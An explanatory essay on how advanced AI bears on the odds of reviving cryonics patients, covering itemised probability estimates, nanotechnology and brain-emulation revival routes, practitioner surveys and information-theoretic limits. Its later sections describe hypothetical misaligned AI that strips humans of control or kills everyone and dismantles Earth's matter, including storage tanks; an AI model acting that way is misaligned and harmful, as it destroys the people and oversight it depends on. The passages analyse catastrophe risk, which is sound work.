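# Advanced AI and the odds of revival from cryonics

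## What a revival estimate contains and where AI enters it

Cryonics is the long-term preservation of a legally dead person's body or brain, in the hope that later technology can bring the person back to life. Practitioners also call it biostasis or brain preservation. Nobody has yet revived a preserved person. Researchers have frozen and revived small organisms such as nematode worms, but never a whole mammal, according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 22 people working in the field. Any estimate of the odds of revival therefore depends on guesses about future science. Many supporters now expect the missing science to come from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence might also end civilisation, and with it the cold storage that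 preserved people depend on.

### From legal death to revival

In the best cases, a standby team waits near the dying person and starts work within about ten minutes of cardiac arrest. The team pumps preservative chemicals through the blood vessels to the brain. Cryopreservation uses cryoprotectants, antifreeze chemicals that limit the growth of ice crystals. The provider then usually stores the body or brain in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Aldehyde preservation uses fixatives such as formaldehyde, which cross-link the brain's molecules and hold its structure in place. Current technology cannot reverse these cross-links. The provider can store the fixed brain at very low temperature or in fluid in a refrigerator.

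The company 21st Century Medicine used fixation and cold to preserve rabbit and pig brains so well that examiners could follow the connections between neurons under an electron microscope. Nobody has published a result of that quality for a whole human brain, or for any brain preserved without fixatives. The advantage of cryopreservation alone is that a gentler future version might be reversible by rewarming.

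Revival depends on whether the preserved brain still holds the information that made the person who they were. Ralph Merkle bases his whole case in *Will Cryonics Work?* on this test. Information-theoretic death occurs when that information is so completely lost that no technology could recover it, and cryonics works if a means of revival arrives before then. The point at which this happens is uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues asked how long after cardiac arrest, with prompt external cooling, it would become impossible to trace 95% of a brain's synapses. Most respondents estimated that the chance of this would reach 50% somewhere between three hours and five days. The loss is also a matter of degree, since some memories could survive and others not.

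Supporters have proposed three routes back:

- Cell repair would map the preserved tissue in fine detail, warm it, and send in microscopic robots to mend the cells where they lie.
- Molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that place and repair individual molecules, would take the brain apart almost atom by atom and rebuild it in working order.
- Whole brain emulation would scan the brain and run a working model of it on a computer. People dispute whether the result would be the same person or a copy. Of the 22 practitioners, 16 at least leaned towards calling it genuine revival.

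### The chain of conditions

A revival estimate is a stated probability that a preserved person will one day live again. Its simplest useful form has four links:

P(revival) = P(enough information is preserved) × P(storage lasts, given that) × P(revival technology arrives, given both) × P(someone in control chooses to use it, given all three)

The words "given that" mean each link's probability assumes the earlier links held, so the links need not be independent. A reader who drops this condition and multiplies four unconditional guesses will usually count the same danger more than once.

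The product is only an estimate of the probability of revival. To decide whether to sign up, a person also needs to put a value on the life that would follow, then compare probability times value with the cost. *Will Cryonics Work?* (Harris, 1989) makes this comparison in years. If revival brings 1,000 years of life, even a 0.23% chance justifies spending about 3% of a 75-year lifespan on cryonics. This calculation assumes that every future year is worth having. If the future were bad enough, the value would be negative, and a higher chance of revival would be a reason against signing up.

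People's decisions about cryonics do not always match their estimates of its success. *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* reports that in the 2023 survey of LessWrong, an online forum with many members interested in AI and cryonics, the median estimated chance of success was 17.5% among people who had signed up and 30% among those who kept putting it off.

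AI affects this calculation in five places. The obvious one is the third link, whose probability rises because superintelligent researchers might build in a few years what human researchers would take centuries to build, or would never build at all.

Faster science also shortens the time a patient must stay in storage. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a 1% risk of failing each year. It would then have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years but only a 13% chance of lasting 200.

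Revival also depends on the survival of civilisation. An AI catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, could make revival fail during storage or at any later stage. One of the practitioners McKenzie and colleagues surveyed expected AI crises to outpace progress on revival and end in "AI dominance", with no revival.

The last two places where AI enters the estimate are who would decide about revival after an AI transition (perhaps a cryonics provider, a government or an AI system) and what sort of life the revived person would lead. A change in any of the five is likely to come with changes in others. For example, an AI that was excellent at science but had no interest in human beings would make the third link almost certain and bring the probability of the fourth close to zero.

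### Two early estimates

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, published one of the fullest itemised estimates, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, on LessWrong in September 2011. He had heard guesses ranging from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in a million, none of them with reasons. He listed 31 ways cryonics could fail and gave each a probability, assuming that nothing earlier in the list had gone wrong.

Thirteen of the rows concern whether a person gets preserved. The largest is a 0.50 chance that the current process does not preserve everything that matters. Kaufman put 0.20 on a mistake by the cryonics staff, 0.20 on the brain's physical state not holding everything that makes a person, 0.10 on no longer being able to afford the arrangement, 0.10 on cryonics being banned before the person dies, and 0.35 on "other". Seven smaller rows, from 0.01 to 0.06, cover botched paperwork, sudden death, degenerative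 brain disease, a provider without capacity, an insurer that does not pay, an obstructive hospital and hostile relatives. Together, the thirteen rows give a 0.86 chance of failure before storage begins.

AI would now have the most effect on the storage and revival rows. The right-hand column is a present-day interpretation and is not part of his estimate.

| Way to fail | Kaufman, 2011 | Where AI would enter |
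|---|---|---|
| All people die | 0.30 | Survival |
| Society falls apart | 0.20 | Survival |
| Lawmakers ban cryonics after the person's death | 0.10 | Storage time; who decides |
| All cryonics companies fail | 0.15 | Storage time |
| The chosen company fails | 0.30 | Storage time |
| The company lets the person thaw | 0.05 | Storage time |
| Other storage failure | 0.30 | Unclear |
| Extracting the information is impossible | 0.10 | None, if the limit is physical |
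| Nobody develops the means to extract it | 0.50 | Capability |
| Nobody is interested in it | 0.30 | Who decides |
| Extraction costs too much | 0.40 | Capability |
| Reviving people in simulation is impossible | 0.03 | None, if the limit is physical |
| Nobody develops the means to simulate people | 0.20 | Capability |
| Lawmakers ban simulated people | 0.10 | Who decides |
| Nobody is interested in running this person | 0.10 | Who decides |
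| Running the person costs too much | 0.05 | Capability |
| Other revival failure | 0.40 | Unclear |

The storage rows combine to a 0.80 chance of failure and the revival rows to 0.93. Including a final 0.05 chance that anything else goes wrong, the total chance of failure is 99.82%, which leaves a 1 in 567 chance of revival. Kaufman estimated that he would pay up to $10,000 a year for guaranteed revival and that cryonics would cost him about $300. He therefore needed odds of 1 in 33 to sign up, far better than the odds he had calculated.

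AI is not on the list. His examples for the extinction row are nuclear war, a comet strike and nanotechnology. Setting the four capability rows to zero, as if superintelligence were sure to deliver cheap extraction and simulation, raises his figure from 1 in 567 to about 1 in 129. Removing every risk after preservation except the two rows about impossibility still raises it to only about 12%, because no later technology can restore information that the preservation process has destroyed.

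Harris, a physician writing in *Cryonics* magazine, had tried something similar 22 years earlier. He adapted an equation that Dale Warren, a chemical engineer, had modelled on the Drake equation for the number of detectable alien civilisations. Harris defined success as a future being who has at least half of the preserved person's memories and feels itself to be that person. He gave each of 13 factors an optimistic and a pessimistic value. Most of the optimistic values are 0.90 or above. The weak points were the survival of the cryonics organisation without decay from within (0.60 to 0.20), the quality of preservation (0.90 to 0.50), society's permission for revival (0.80 to 0.50), and the survival of humanity and its cryonics organisations through the development of nanotechnology (0.50 to 0.20). Multiplying the factors gives a 15% chance of success with the optimistic values and 0.23%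 with the pessimistic ones.

Harris treats nanotechnology much as current discussion treats AI, as both the tool that revives people and the weapon that might kill everyone first. He was nearly sure that people would build it if physics allowed, but he doubted that they would survive it. Faster science therefore adds little to his estimate. If the technology were certain to be developed and affordable, his optimistic figure would rise only from 15% to 16%, while the same change would more than quadruple Kaufman's. How much a reader should expect AI to help depends heavily on which steps seemed unlikely to begin with.

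Neither total deserves much weight as a forecast. Kaufman marked his numbers as out of date within days, and about a year later, in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, he lowered his estimate to 1 in 1,500. This was mainly because he raised the chance that current methods preserve too little from 0.50 to 0.95 after reading a neuroscientist's comment on synaptic damage. Five acquaintances who worked through much the same questions with him gave estimates between 1 in 2 and 1 in 44.

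The method also has known faults. R. Michael Perry, replying in the same issue as Harris, pointed out that seven of the 13 factors were social conditions that would tend to hold or fail together. He merged them into one, adjusted some of the others, and got an estimate of 13% to 77%. Kaufman's use of conditional rows avoids this problem in principle, provided people can actually make thirty such judgements.

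The result also depends on how many steps the process is divided into. A commenter on Kaufman's follow-up observed that someone unwilling to go above 99% on any step can divide a process into a hundred steps and arrive at 37%. The economist Robin Hanson found a similar problem when he polled people on each step and also on the total. In *Cryonics Chances* (2024), the product of the typical answers for each step was about 60 times smaller than the total that respondents gave directly. Max More (2023), in *What is the probability of cryonics working?*, concludes that the exercise is good for finding the weak points and that nobody should take the final number very seriously. That seems right, and the two estimates are most useful here for finding those weak points.

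### Figures that assume civilisation survives

Some published figures include the chance that civilisation collapses or humanity dies out. Others set it aside. Both kinds go by the name of "the probability that cryonics works", and comparing them directly is a mistake. If revival cannot happen after a collapse, the two are related as follows:

overall probability = P(civilisation survives) × P(revival, given that it survives)

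Kaufman's and Harris's totals are overall figures, while Merkle's is conditional. Merkle puts the chance of success at 85% or higher, "discounting dystopian futures" and assuming that preservation is good and that molecular nanotechnology develops more or less as expected. Much of the gap between this and 1 in 567 comes from these assumptions rather than from disagreement about the science, because most of the large rows in Kaufman's list are things that Merkle assumes will go well.

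Respondents to the annual LessWrong survey also give a conditional estimate, the chance that an average person frozen today will be restored to life if no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. The Brain Preservation Foundation reported in *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* that the most common answer in 2014 was 10%. A respondent who gave that answer and expected a 30% chance of such a catastrophe would put the overall chance of revival at 7%. The practitioners' figures for the technical feasibility of each revival route also exclude the risk that humanity won't last that long.

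The conditions an estimate assumes can affect it more than any technical dispute. Removing the factor for surviving nanotechnology from Harris's equation raises his range from 0.23%–15% to roughly 1%–30%, even though his estimates for freezing, storage and repair stay the same.

Estimates are also comparable only if they concern the same people. For example, More cites two forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site: a 5.8% chance that a person frozen today would wake up, and a 58% chance that anyone would be revived or emulated before 2200. Both can be right, because the second requires only one success.

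AI makes the conversion harder than the formula suggests, because it is unclear what counts as survival. A misaligned AI, one that does not pursue what the people it is meant to serve would want, might leave the power stations running and the storage tanks cold while humans lost all say in what happened next. It is unclear whether survey respondents who ruled out a "catastrophe destroying civilization" also ruled out this outcome. In 2011, a commenter on *Community veterans were more likely to believe in Many Worlds*, a LessWrong survey analysis, noted that an overall estimate has to include the chance that friendly AI beats unfriendly AI.

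## The case that superintelligent science makes revival feasible

Supporters of cryonics argue that if civilisation comes through an AI transition with the storage tanks still cold, the arrival of revival technology, the third link in the chain, goes from doubtful to likely for anyone whose brain still holds the necessary information. They reason that a preserved brain is an arrangement of molecules, which known physics allows machines to examine and rebuild. In their view, designing and running those machines is intellectual work, which superintelligence would do better and much faster than people.

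### From *Engines of Creation* to *Cryostasis Revival*

The argument is about forty years old. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, spoke about it in May 1985 at a life-extension conference at Lake Tahoe. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) predicted that computer-aided design and robotics would cut the time it takes to develop new technology to a fraction of what planners assumed. He expected this to begin in 20 years, give or take ten.

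The same design software would speed up work on molecular machines. Genetic engineers in 1985 could already make any protein they specified, but they did not know which proteins would fold into useful shapes. Drexler argued that once they learned this, they could build protein machines and use them to build tougher ones. This work would eventually lead to the assembler, a machine that could put together almost any chemically reasonable arrangement of atoms. Assemblers could then build repair machines small enough to work inside a cell.

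Those machines would need computers, and Drexler estimated how small the computers could be. The wires on a chip of the time were about three microns wide. A mechanical computer could signal by pushing and pulling rods of carbon atoms about three angstroms wide, which is 10,000 times narrower. Shrinking every dimension by that ratio would reduce a computer to a trillionth of its volume, and about a million microprocessors like the Apple Macintosh's would fit in the space of one human cell.

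Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) gave AI a much larger role. He separated "social AI", which could hold a conversation, from "technical AI", which could do engineering and science, and thought technical AI would matter more and might come sooner. His main evidence was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat at Stanford that designed fleets for a naval war game and won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the results and the program with 40%.

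From there Drexler extrapolated a long way, to brain-like machines, built by assemblers, that could think a million times faster than a person because electronic signals travel about that much faster than nerve signals. Such a machine would do a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds. Even if human scientists would need a million years to develop general cell repair machines, as a sceptic might think, he argued that AI systems of that speed would finish the job "in a single calendar year".

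This arithmetic holds only if thinking takes up most of the research time. Drexler saw the problem and answered that molecular machines could build apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. But those machines would have to exist first. Until somebody builds the first assembler, a fast designer has to rely on simulation and on ordinary laboratories, where experiments would take as long as they do now.

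The book also describes a revival. Machines that work at liquid-nitrogen temperature clear the glassy cryoprotectant from the blood vessels and cells and replace it with a temporary scaffold. After warming, small devices in each cell examine the molecules and send their structures and positions to a larger computer there. That computer identifies the molecules, works out which cell structures they belong to and directs the repairs. The devices keep the cell's own machinery blocked until the repairs are complete, then release it step by step. Doctors would begin with people preserved by the best methods and work back to those preserved by cruder ones. In this account, AI mainly helps by designing the machines beforehand. Drexler thought programming them would be harder than building them.

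Forty years on, the record is mixed. AI systems now predict the folded shapes of proteins, which bears directly on the first stage of Drexler's path. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared a Nobel Prize for this work. But nobody has built an assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley, also a Nobel laureate, publicly disputed the science. Drexler's book is better read as a claim about what is possible than as a timetable. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (2015), the book aimed to estimate the boundary between what seems likely to be possible and what does not.

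Merkle addressed the computation needed for molecular repair in *Molecular Repair of the Brain*, published in *Cryonics* magazine in October 1989. The magazine's editors believed it was the first detailed study of whether that computation could be carried out (*Cryonics*, 1989). Gregory Fahy, a cryobiologist who later helped develop the combination of fixation and cold used on the rabbit and pig brains, called the paper seminal. In a critique of the same title, Fahy (1991) described it as an attempt to show by logical and mathematical argument that cryonics was likely to be feasible.

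Merkle's case rests on the limits of chemistry and physics, and it doesn't need a superintelligent designer. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), he asked whether repairing frozen tissue lay within those limits, and wrote of medical facilities in the late 21st or 22nd century. His *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018), a plan for people stored by the American cryonics organisation Alcor, lists repair in place, scanning followed by physical restoration, and scanning followed by emulation. Repair in place would need "cryobots", medical robots able to operate in frozen tissue. Merkle expected the cryonics community to have to play a major part in developing them, which is a more modest expectation than that superintelligence will deliver revival as a by-product of curing everything else.

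Other scenarios divide the work differently. In *A Cryopreservation Revival Scenario Using Molecular Nanotechnology*, tiny computers inside the tissue coordinate the repair at low temperature, connected by data cables to larger computers outside. Alcor's *"Realistic" Scenario for Nanotechnological Repair of the Frozen Human Brain* (1991) relies less on machines, which would make gross structural repairs between about −100 and −30 °C and then leave much of the finer work to the cells' self-repair at warmer temperatures.

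Robert Freitas, who writes on medical nanotechnology, treats the subject at much greater length in his book *Cryostasis Revival* (2022). McKenzie and colleagues summarise two of its schemes. In "conventional cell repair", machines clear out the blood vessels and line them with moving cilia that carry materials. Sensors inside the vessels scan the surrounding tissue at a resolution of about 100 nanometres. A computer calculates a repair plan from the scan, and nanorobots carry it out. This scheme fails if anything essential to the person is too small for the sensors to detect.

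The other scheme, which relies on molecular nanotechnology, scans the brain in about a thousand times more detail while taking it apart. Machines then build a new body to the same pattern, or put the original molecules back after storing and repairing them. Freitas expects keeping the original molecules to be slower and more expensive.

Drexler relied on AI to invent the technology. The later schemes of Merkle and Freitas need an enormous amount of reliable computation during the repair, but it could follow methods that people had worked out. Supporters today who put their hopes in superintelligence usually expect it both to invent the technology and to do the computation for the repair.

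### What AI would contribute at each step

Every route to revival starts with scanning the brain. A brain of 1.2 litres contains about 10^18 cubes that are 100 nanometres on a side, or about 10^27 cubes that are 0.1 nanometres on a side, roughly the size of an atom. No human workforce could inspect even the coarser scan, so software must decide where to look, align the images, and trace each nerve fibre through them. Advanced AI might also design faster instruments, but they would still have to physically image the tissue.

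Brain mapping already depends on machine-learning software. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of American laboratories, published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and around half a billion synapses. Machine-learning programs traced the cells through electron-microscope images, and people corrected the errors, which takes so much labour that it limits how much tissue anyone can map. Michał Januszewski and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with PATHFINDER, an AI system that joins fragments of traced neurons by judging whether the result has a plausible shape. McKenzie and colleagues note that axons without a fatty sheath are the hardest fibres to follow because they are long and very thin.

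These results are good evidence that AI can do much of the work of reading a brain scan, but weaker evidence that it could do so for a preserved person. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the MICrONS sample. The mouse tissue also came from a laboratory where researchers controlled the moment of death and the fixation, whereas a preserved person's brain has often gone without blood flow for hours.

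The second step, inferring what the damaged parts looked like before, is in some ways easier than it sounds. In an illustrated account from 1985, published by the Foresight Institute, Drexler argued that a computer within a cell could identify even moderately damaged molecules using methods he could already describe in detail. The computer could then use these molecules to identify the structures they came from. For instance, a strand that contains tubulin is a microtubule, one of the cell's internal struts.

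Advanced AI would extend this from molecules to whole neurons. A system trained on millions of healthy brain cells would learn how branches usually run, how synapses usually look, and how tissue usually deforms as it shrinks or cracks. It could then work backwards from the damage to the most likely original structure. PATHFINDER uses a simple form of this method to assess shape, but joining fragments in good tissue is much easier than rebuilding decayed structure. Researchers could test the harder task now by taking a finished map, degrading the images in the way that hours without blood flow degrade a brain, and scoring how much of the known wiring the software recovers.

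People would depend on AI most for planning the repair. The plan has to specify what happens to every cell, and in what order, without disturbing neighbouring structures that the machines have not yet recorded. Drexler thought the task smaller than it looks because a body can be ill in more ways than it can be healthy. A repair program given the normal range for a synapse can correct a departure from it without identifying the cause. This works well for parts that are much alike in everyone, but badly for the pattern of connections, since an unusual connection might be damage or part of a memory.

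Revival would still require trials, even with better planning. In *Engines of Creation*, doctors revive animals preserved with the techniques of the 1980s before they try to revive a person preserved that way. A failed attempt on a person might destroy the only copy of the information, although a complete scan beforehand would reduce that risk.

The last step is to build a working body or run an emulation. For a body, Drexler expected doctors to grow new organs from the person's own cells, so most damage below the neck would not matter. AI would help with this much as it would help the rest of medicine. An emulation needs rules for turning an image of a neuron into a model of how that neuron behaves. Kenneth Hayworth, a co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation, proposed in 2010 to slice a chemically fixed brain, scan the sections with an electron microscope and emulate the brain from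 the images. Critics replied that such images contain no molecular information.

AI might learn the missing rules from tissue where researchers have recorded both structure and activity. The MICrONS team collected such data on a small scale, recording about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos and then mapping the same piece of cortex. Nobody knows whether AI can learn the rules well enough to reproduce a particular person from structure alone. If it can't, emulation needs a molecular scan and loses most of its advantage over nanotechnology at the scanning stage.

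### What practitioners think is feasible

The best available figures on the three routes come from a survey by McKenzie and colleagues, who invited 46 people working in biostasis and received 22 replies between April and June 2025. They asked for the probability that each route would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier.

| Route | Mean probability that it is ever technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 | Respondents who expected it to be available first |
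|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | 62% | 15 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 53% | 2 |
| Conventional cell repair | 23% | 5 |

The 62% figure is far higher than a typical preserved person's chance of revival. Respondents were asked to imagine a future in which technology had advanced far enough for these methods to exist, if they are ever practical, and in which the storage organisations had kept people preserved until then. They were also asked to ignore whether humanity and those organisations would last that long. The word "any" makes the condition easier still to meet, because one success with the best-preserved brain would be enough.

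The group is also self-selected. Its members chose to work on preservation, some of them earn their living from it, and the authors recruited them through a conference and their own contacts. With only 22 replies, a few changed answers would move the averages noticeably. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist who studies brain preservation, reported lower figures from surveys of people outside the field. Neuroscientists gave a median of 40% that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave 25% that someone preserved this way could ever be revived. Those questions differ from the one the practitioners answered, so the gap only roughly indicates how much enthusiasm raises the practitioners' estimates.

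Superintelligence has little effect on the 62% estimate, because the question asked what would "ever" be feasible in a world that already had the necessary technology, so faster research could not raise the odds. Practitioners gave a mean probability of 26% that nobody would develop a revival method even though one was possible, assuming everything else went well. An AI that was superb at science and willing to do the work could remove most of that risk. Practitioners put the chance that current preservation is inadequate even under ideal conditions at 38%, and much of that risk would remain even with such an AI.

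### Whether uploading is easier than reversing ageing

Several AI company leaders expect AI to cure most diseases, and some expect it to let people live as long as they want. In 2026 Zeleznikow-Johnston pointed out that these expectations are hard to reconcile with a belief that well-preserved brains are beyond saving. He argued that using AI to upload someone whose brain structure was well preserved looks considerably easier than using it to reverse ageing in a living body. He made this comparison while arguing that brain preservation is a reason not to rush AI.

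Uploading a fixed brain may well be easier than treating ageing, because the brain does not change while engineers study it. They can cut it up, scan it for years, wait for better software and, if an emulation is faulty, try again from the same data. A doctor treating an ageing person has to change the chemistry of trillions of cells while keeping them all working, and a serious mistake kills the patient. Uploading also involves only the brain, while ageing affects every organ.

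Ageing research, however, gets better feedback than revival research, because it can make partial progress and measure it. *Engines of Creation* already cited drugs and diets that had lengthened the lives of laboratory mice by 25 to 45 percent. A treatment that restores one organ is also useful before anyone can restore the rest. By contrast, nobody has yet decoded a memory from a preserved brain, let alone run an emulation of a mammal that behaves like the original animal. Researchers working on memory decoding expect a first success within about five years. Until then, developers have no intermediate result that shows whether a scan captured the person.

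Drexler also put the two achievements in the opposite order. In his scenario, biomedical engineers first learn to stop and reverse ageing, and doctors then use the same repair machines on preserved people. That order makes sense for someone who wants to return in a biological body, because revival then requires nearly everything that rejuvenation does, plus repairing the damage from preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston's order makes sense only for emulation, and so only for people who would accept an emulation as themselves.

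The comparison with ageing therefore seems plausible for a well-preserved brain, but nobody has yet shown a whole human brain preserved that well. For most people now in storage, the harder problem may be working out what the tissue originally looked like, and success against ageing would be little evidence that we could do this.

### What intelligence cannot restore

The main objection to this argument is that no amount of intelligence can recover information that is gone. Drexler accepted this from the start, and *Engines of Creation* calls the loss of information through obliterated structure the most important limit on repair. Cell repair machines could regrow brain tissue destroyed by a stroke but could not recover the memories stored there, just as a restorer could not remake a tapestry from its stirred ashes. McKenzie and colleagues use the example of Linear A, an ancient script that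 scholars cannot read because too little of it survives.

Information theory makes the point exact. The preserved tissue depends on the original brain, and any reconstruction depends on the tissue:

original brain → preserved tissue → reconstruction

A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(original; reconstruction) ≤ I(original; preserved tissue)

where I(A; B), the mutual information, measures how much knowing B narrows down A. Processing can bring out information that is hard to see, but it cannot add information about the original. This holds for a superintelligence as much as for a human with a microscope. Suppose that damage has broken an axon and that its remains fit two possible destinations equally well. The best possible guess is right half the time. Over many such breaks, the AI would restore about half of the connections correctly and would have no way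 to tell which half.

Supporters reply that critics tend to confuse damage with loss of information. An editorial in *Cryonics* (2016) calls this mistake "repair denialism" and argues that damage counts against cryonics only if nobody can work out the original state from the damaged one. A patient reader can still piece together a torn page, for example. Cracks, displaced membranes and chemical cross-links may all be damage of this kind, since each leaves traces of the original structure.

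How far the reply succeeds depends on how much redundancy the brain has, meaning how much it records in more than one place. Drexler uses DNA to show how powerful redundancy can be. If one letter in a million has mutated in each of three cells, a machine that compares the three and takes the majority will get any given letter wrong only about once in a trillion times. But this method relies on every cell carrying a copy of the same DNA, whereas a person has only one brain, so any redundancy has to lie within it.

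The brain seems to have some redundancy. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues (2019), who cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex of mice, destroying thousands of synapses. The neurons still responded to much the same orientations of lines as before. This is encouraging, but a preference for a certain angle is a simple property that many inputs support. A memory of a specific event may depend on far fewer connections, and nobody knows how many of them a brain can lose before the memory disappears.

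An AI that had studied millions of brains could use that general knowledge to fill part of the gap, restoring a damaged region to something typical and healthy. The revived person would then be able to see, speak and walk. But a typical region would lack what distinguished this person from others, so a convincing repair could hide a large loss of memory and character. A separate proposal is to give the AI outside records, such as writings and DNA, to supply evidence missing from the tissue.

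Revival depends on the information that remains in the stored tissue and its container. Some advocates go further and say that physics never destroys information, so even cremation leaves it recoverable in principle. That principle is of little use here, because cremation spreads the relevant traces through hot gas and radiation that nobody collects.

The evidence on how much remains is weakest for brains preserved by cold alone. Cryoprotectant draws water out of the brain and can shrink it considerably, which makes synapses hard to identify under the microscope. The shrinkage may be harmless distortion that software could undo, or it may conceal real breaks. Of 21 practitioners, 17 said that traceable connections in enough samples would convince them that most long-term memories had probably survived. The other four said that no measurement of this kind could convince them.

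Superintelligence should raise, perhaps by a lot, the chance of recovering information that is scrambled but still present, though it should not help with a brain that decayed for several days at room temperature before being cooled.

### Revival without superintelligence

Revival might also come from ordinary science over a longer period. The clearest case is reversible cryopreservation, in which doctors cool a person and later rewarm them without any molecular repair. Of the 19 practitioners who gave a date for a 50% chance of success in humans, 15 chose the 2070–2100 period or earlier. When asked for a date at which they would be 90% confident, 14 of 20 chose a time after 2100 or never. The method would help only people preserved with it, since it could not undo the damage in those stored earlier.

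Without superintelligence, the most likely route to revival for people preserved today is emulation. Hayworth's scheme uses embedding, slicing and electron microscopy, all of which exist, and McKenzie and colleagues mention existing techniques that could be developed to map molecules as well. Tracing the neurons would still require capable software, but PATHFINDER is a narrow tool, and its successors need not be better than people at science in general. Cost and the unsolved problem of turning structure into behaviour would be serious obstacles.

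Human engineers might also develop molecular repair. Drexler thought even a pessimist could accept that a hundred years of steady work would be enough to develop cell repair machines, once scientists had assemblers to build their instruments. Merkle's 1992 forecast extended into the twenty-first century. There is little evidence for either forecast, but both show that the technical case for revival came before the expectation of superintelligence and does not depend on it.

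The slower route would require longer storage, though, and so give a provider more years in which to fail.

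## The case that AI catastrophe makes revival unlikely

Supporters who expect superintelligence to develop the science needed for revival assume that civilisation will survive its arrival. Some people who take cryonics seriously doubt this and conclude that cryonics is a poor bet. A preserved person needs a working storage facility now and a civilisation capable of reviving them later. An AI catastrophe would probably destroy one or both, so the odds of revival fall as the risk of catastrophe rises.

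In October 2025, a LessWrong member asked how cryonics makes sense when the risk to humanity is so high. They expected most catastrophes to destroy the preserved people, their storage facilities or the whole world, and feared that a misaligned superintelligence might revive anyone still preserved for its own purposes. An Alcor member agreed in a reply that cryonics becomes a worse deal the more likely people are to die in such a catastrophe.

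### How far a given risk lowers the odds

Let c be the probability of an AI catastrophe, r the chance of revival without one, and r′ the chance of revival after one. Then

P(revival) = (1 − c) × r + c × r′

People who hold this position set r′, the chance of revival after an AI catastrophe, close to zero. The overall chance of revival is then about (1 − c) × r, where c is the chance of catastrophe and r is the chance of revival without one. Raising c from 10% to 25% cuts the overall chance by a sixth, and raising it from 10% to 90% cuts it by eight-ninths.

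The risk of an AI catastrophe changes someone's decision about cryonics only if it pushes their estimated chance of revival below the minimum they require. Kaufman needed at least a 1 in 33 chance to sign up. Someone with the same minimum who estimated a 10% chance of revival without a catastrophe could accept a catastrophe risk of up to about 70%. If their estimate were 4%, they could accept only about 24%. A moderate AI risk therefore matters mainly to people whose estimates were already close to their minimum, while a risk well above half would deter many others.

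### Randall, Yudkowsky and the charge of not updating

Martin Randall argued on LessWrong in 2025 that cryonics is less attractive than it used to be if superintelligence is coming soon and is likely to end badly, though it could still be the right choice for people with certain preferences and beliefs. He thought some supporters had not followed this argument through. He expected cryonics to become rarer and some supporters to announce that they had changed their minds, but he had not seen this happen. He wondered whether support for cryonics had become a "cached thought", an opinion that people repeat without reconsidering the reasons for it.

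Randall contrasted these supporters with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long written about cryonics and the dangers of AI. In Randall's account, Yudkowsky promoted cryonics forcefully in 2010, then became more pessimistic about AI and quieter about cryonics. More recently, he had described signing up for cryonics as better than rushing to build a superintelligent paradise.

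Yudkowsky's statements support the beginning and end of this account better than the middle. In his 2010 post "Normal Cryonics", he wrote that anyone who can afford children can afford to sign them up for cryonics, and that a parent who doesn't is "a lousy parent". In his recent remarks, he was replying to people on Twitter who wanted AI quickly because they saw it as their best chance of escaping death. He suggested cryonics as the better way to pursue that hope, which is still an endorsement. Neither statement shows that he stopped talking about cryonics in between, or that fear of AI was the reason if he did.

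His view of AI is also compatible with recommending cryonics. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he declines to put a percentage on the risk. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares claim that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Cryonics could still work if nobody builds it.

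Randall's charge against other supporters is harder to judge. The odds people state only loosely predict whether they sign up, so a supporter could have lowered their estimate without cancelling anything. Some may also think that an early superintelligence would partly offset the danger by shortening the time in storage. A high risk of catastrophe also makes pensions and long training courses less valuable, so it weakens the case for cryonics less when the alternative is another long-term plan than when it is a holiday this year.

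### What each kind of catastrophe does to storage

Setting r′ close to zero is right for only some catastrophes. It is most clearly right if a misaligned AI kills everyone and puts the Earth's matter to other uses. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, so an AI with sufficiently advanced machines would have a reason to take apart oceans, rock and buildings. This would destroy the storage tanks too. No preservation method would help, and a remote site would only delay their destruction. Revival would remain possible only if the AI scanned the brains first or kept them as a record of its origins. Some supporters think an AI might do this, because preserved brains take few resources to keep and it could not replace them.

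AI might also cause human extinction without damaging the storage buildings or tanks, but nobody would be left to refill the tanks. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who pioneered the methods behind current AI, named engineered viruses among the ways AI could kill everyone, as International Business Times reported.

A liquid nitrogen storage tank works like a large vacuum flask and needs no electricity, so a power cut does no immediate harm. But the nitrogen slowly boils away, and staff have to top it up. Without deliveries, the contents would stay cold for weeks or months, depending on the tank, and would then thaw and decay.

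Aldehyde-preserved brains depend much less on supplies. A writer hired by Nectome, a company that offers this kind of preservation, claims that fixed brains would keep indefinitely at temperatures found in nature, such as in Arctic permafrost, even if the company failed. This is plausible because the fixative does more than the cold to hold the structure in place, but nobody has tested it over centuries. Aldehydes bind proteins much better than they bind fats, so some slow damage could continue. The brains would also need to be in the permafrost before a catastrophe began, because staff at a failing facility might be unable to move them there.

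The difference between the two methods matters most after a collapse that people survive. Survivors short of food and fuel would have little reason to make liquid nitrogen for the dead. Fixed brains stored in natural cold might last until people rebuilt an advanced society, but someone would still have to know where the brains were. Rebuilding could take a very long time, and some people doubt it would happen at all, because industry has already used up the easily reached fuels and ores. The rebuilt society would also need emulation or molecular repair to revive anyone.

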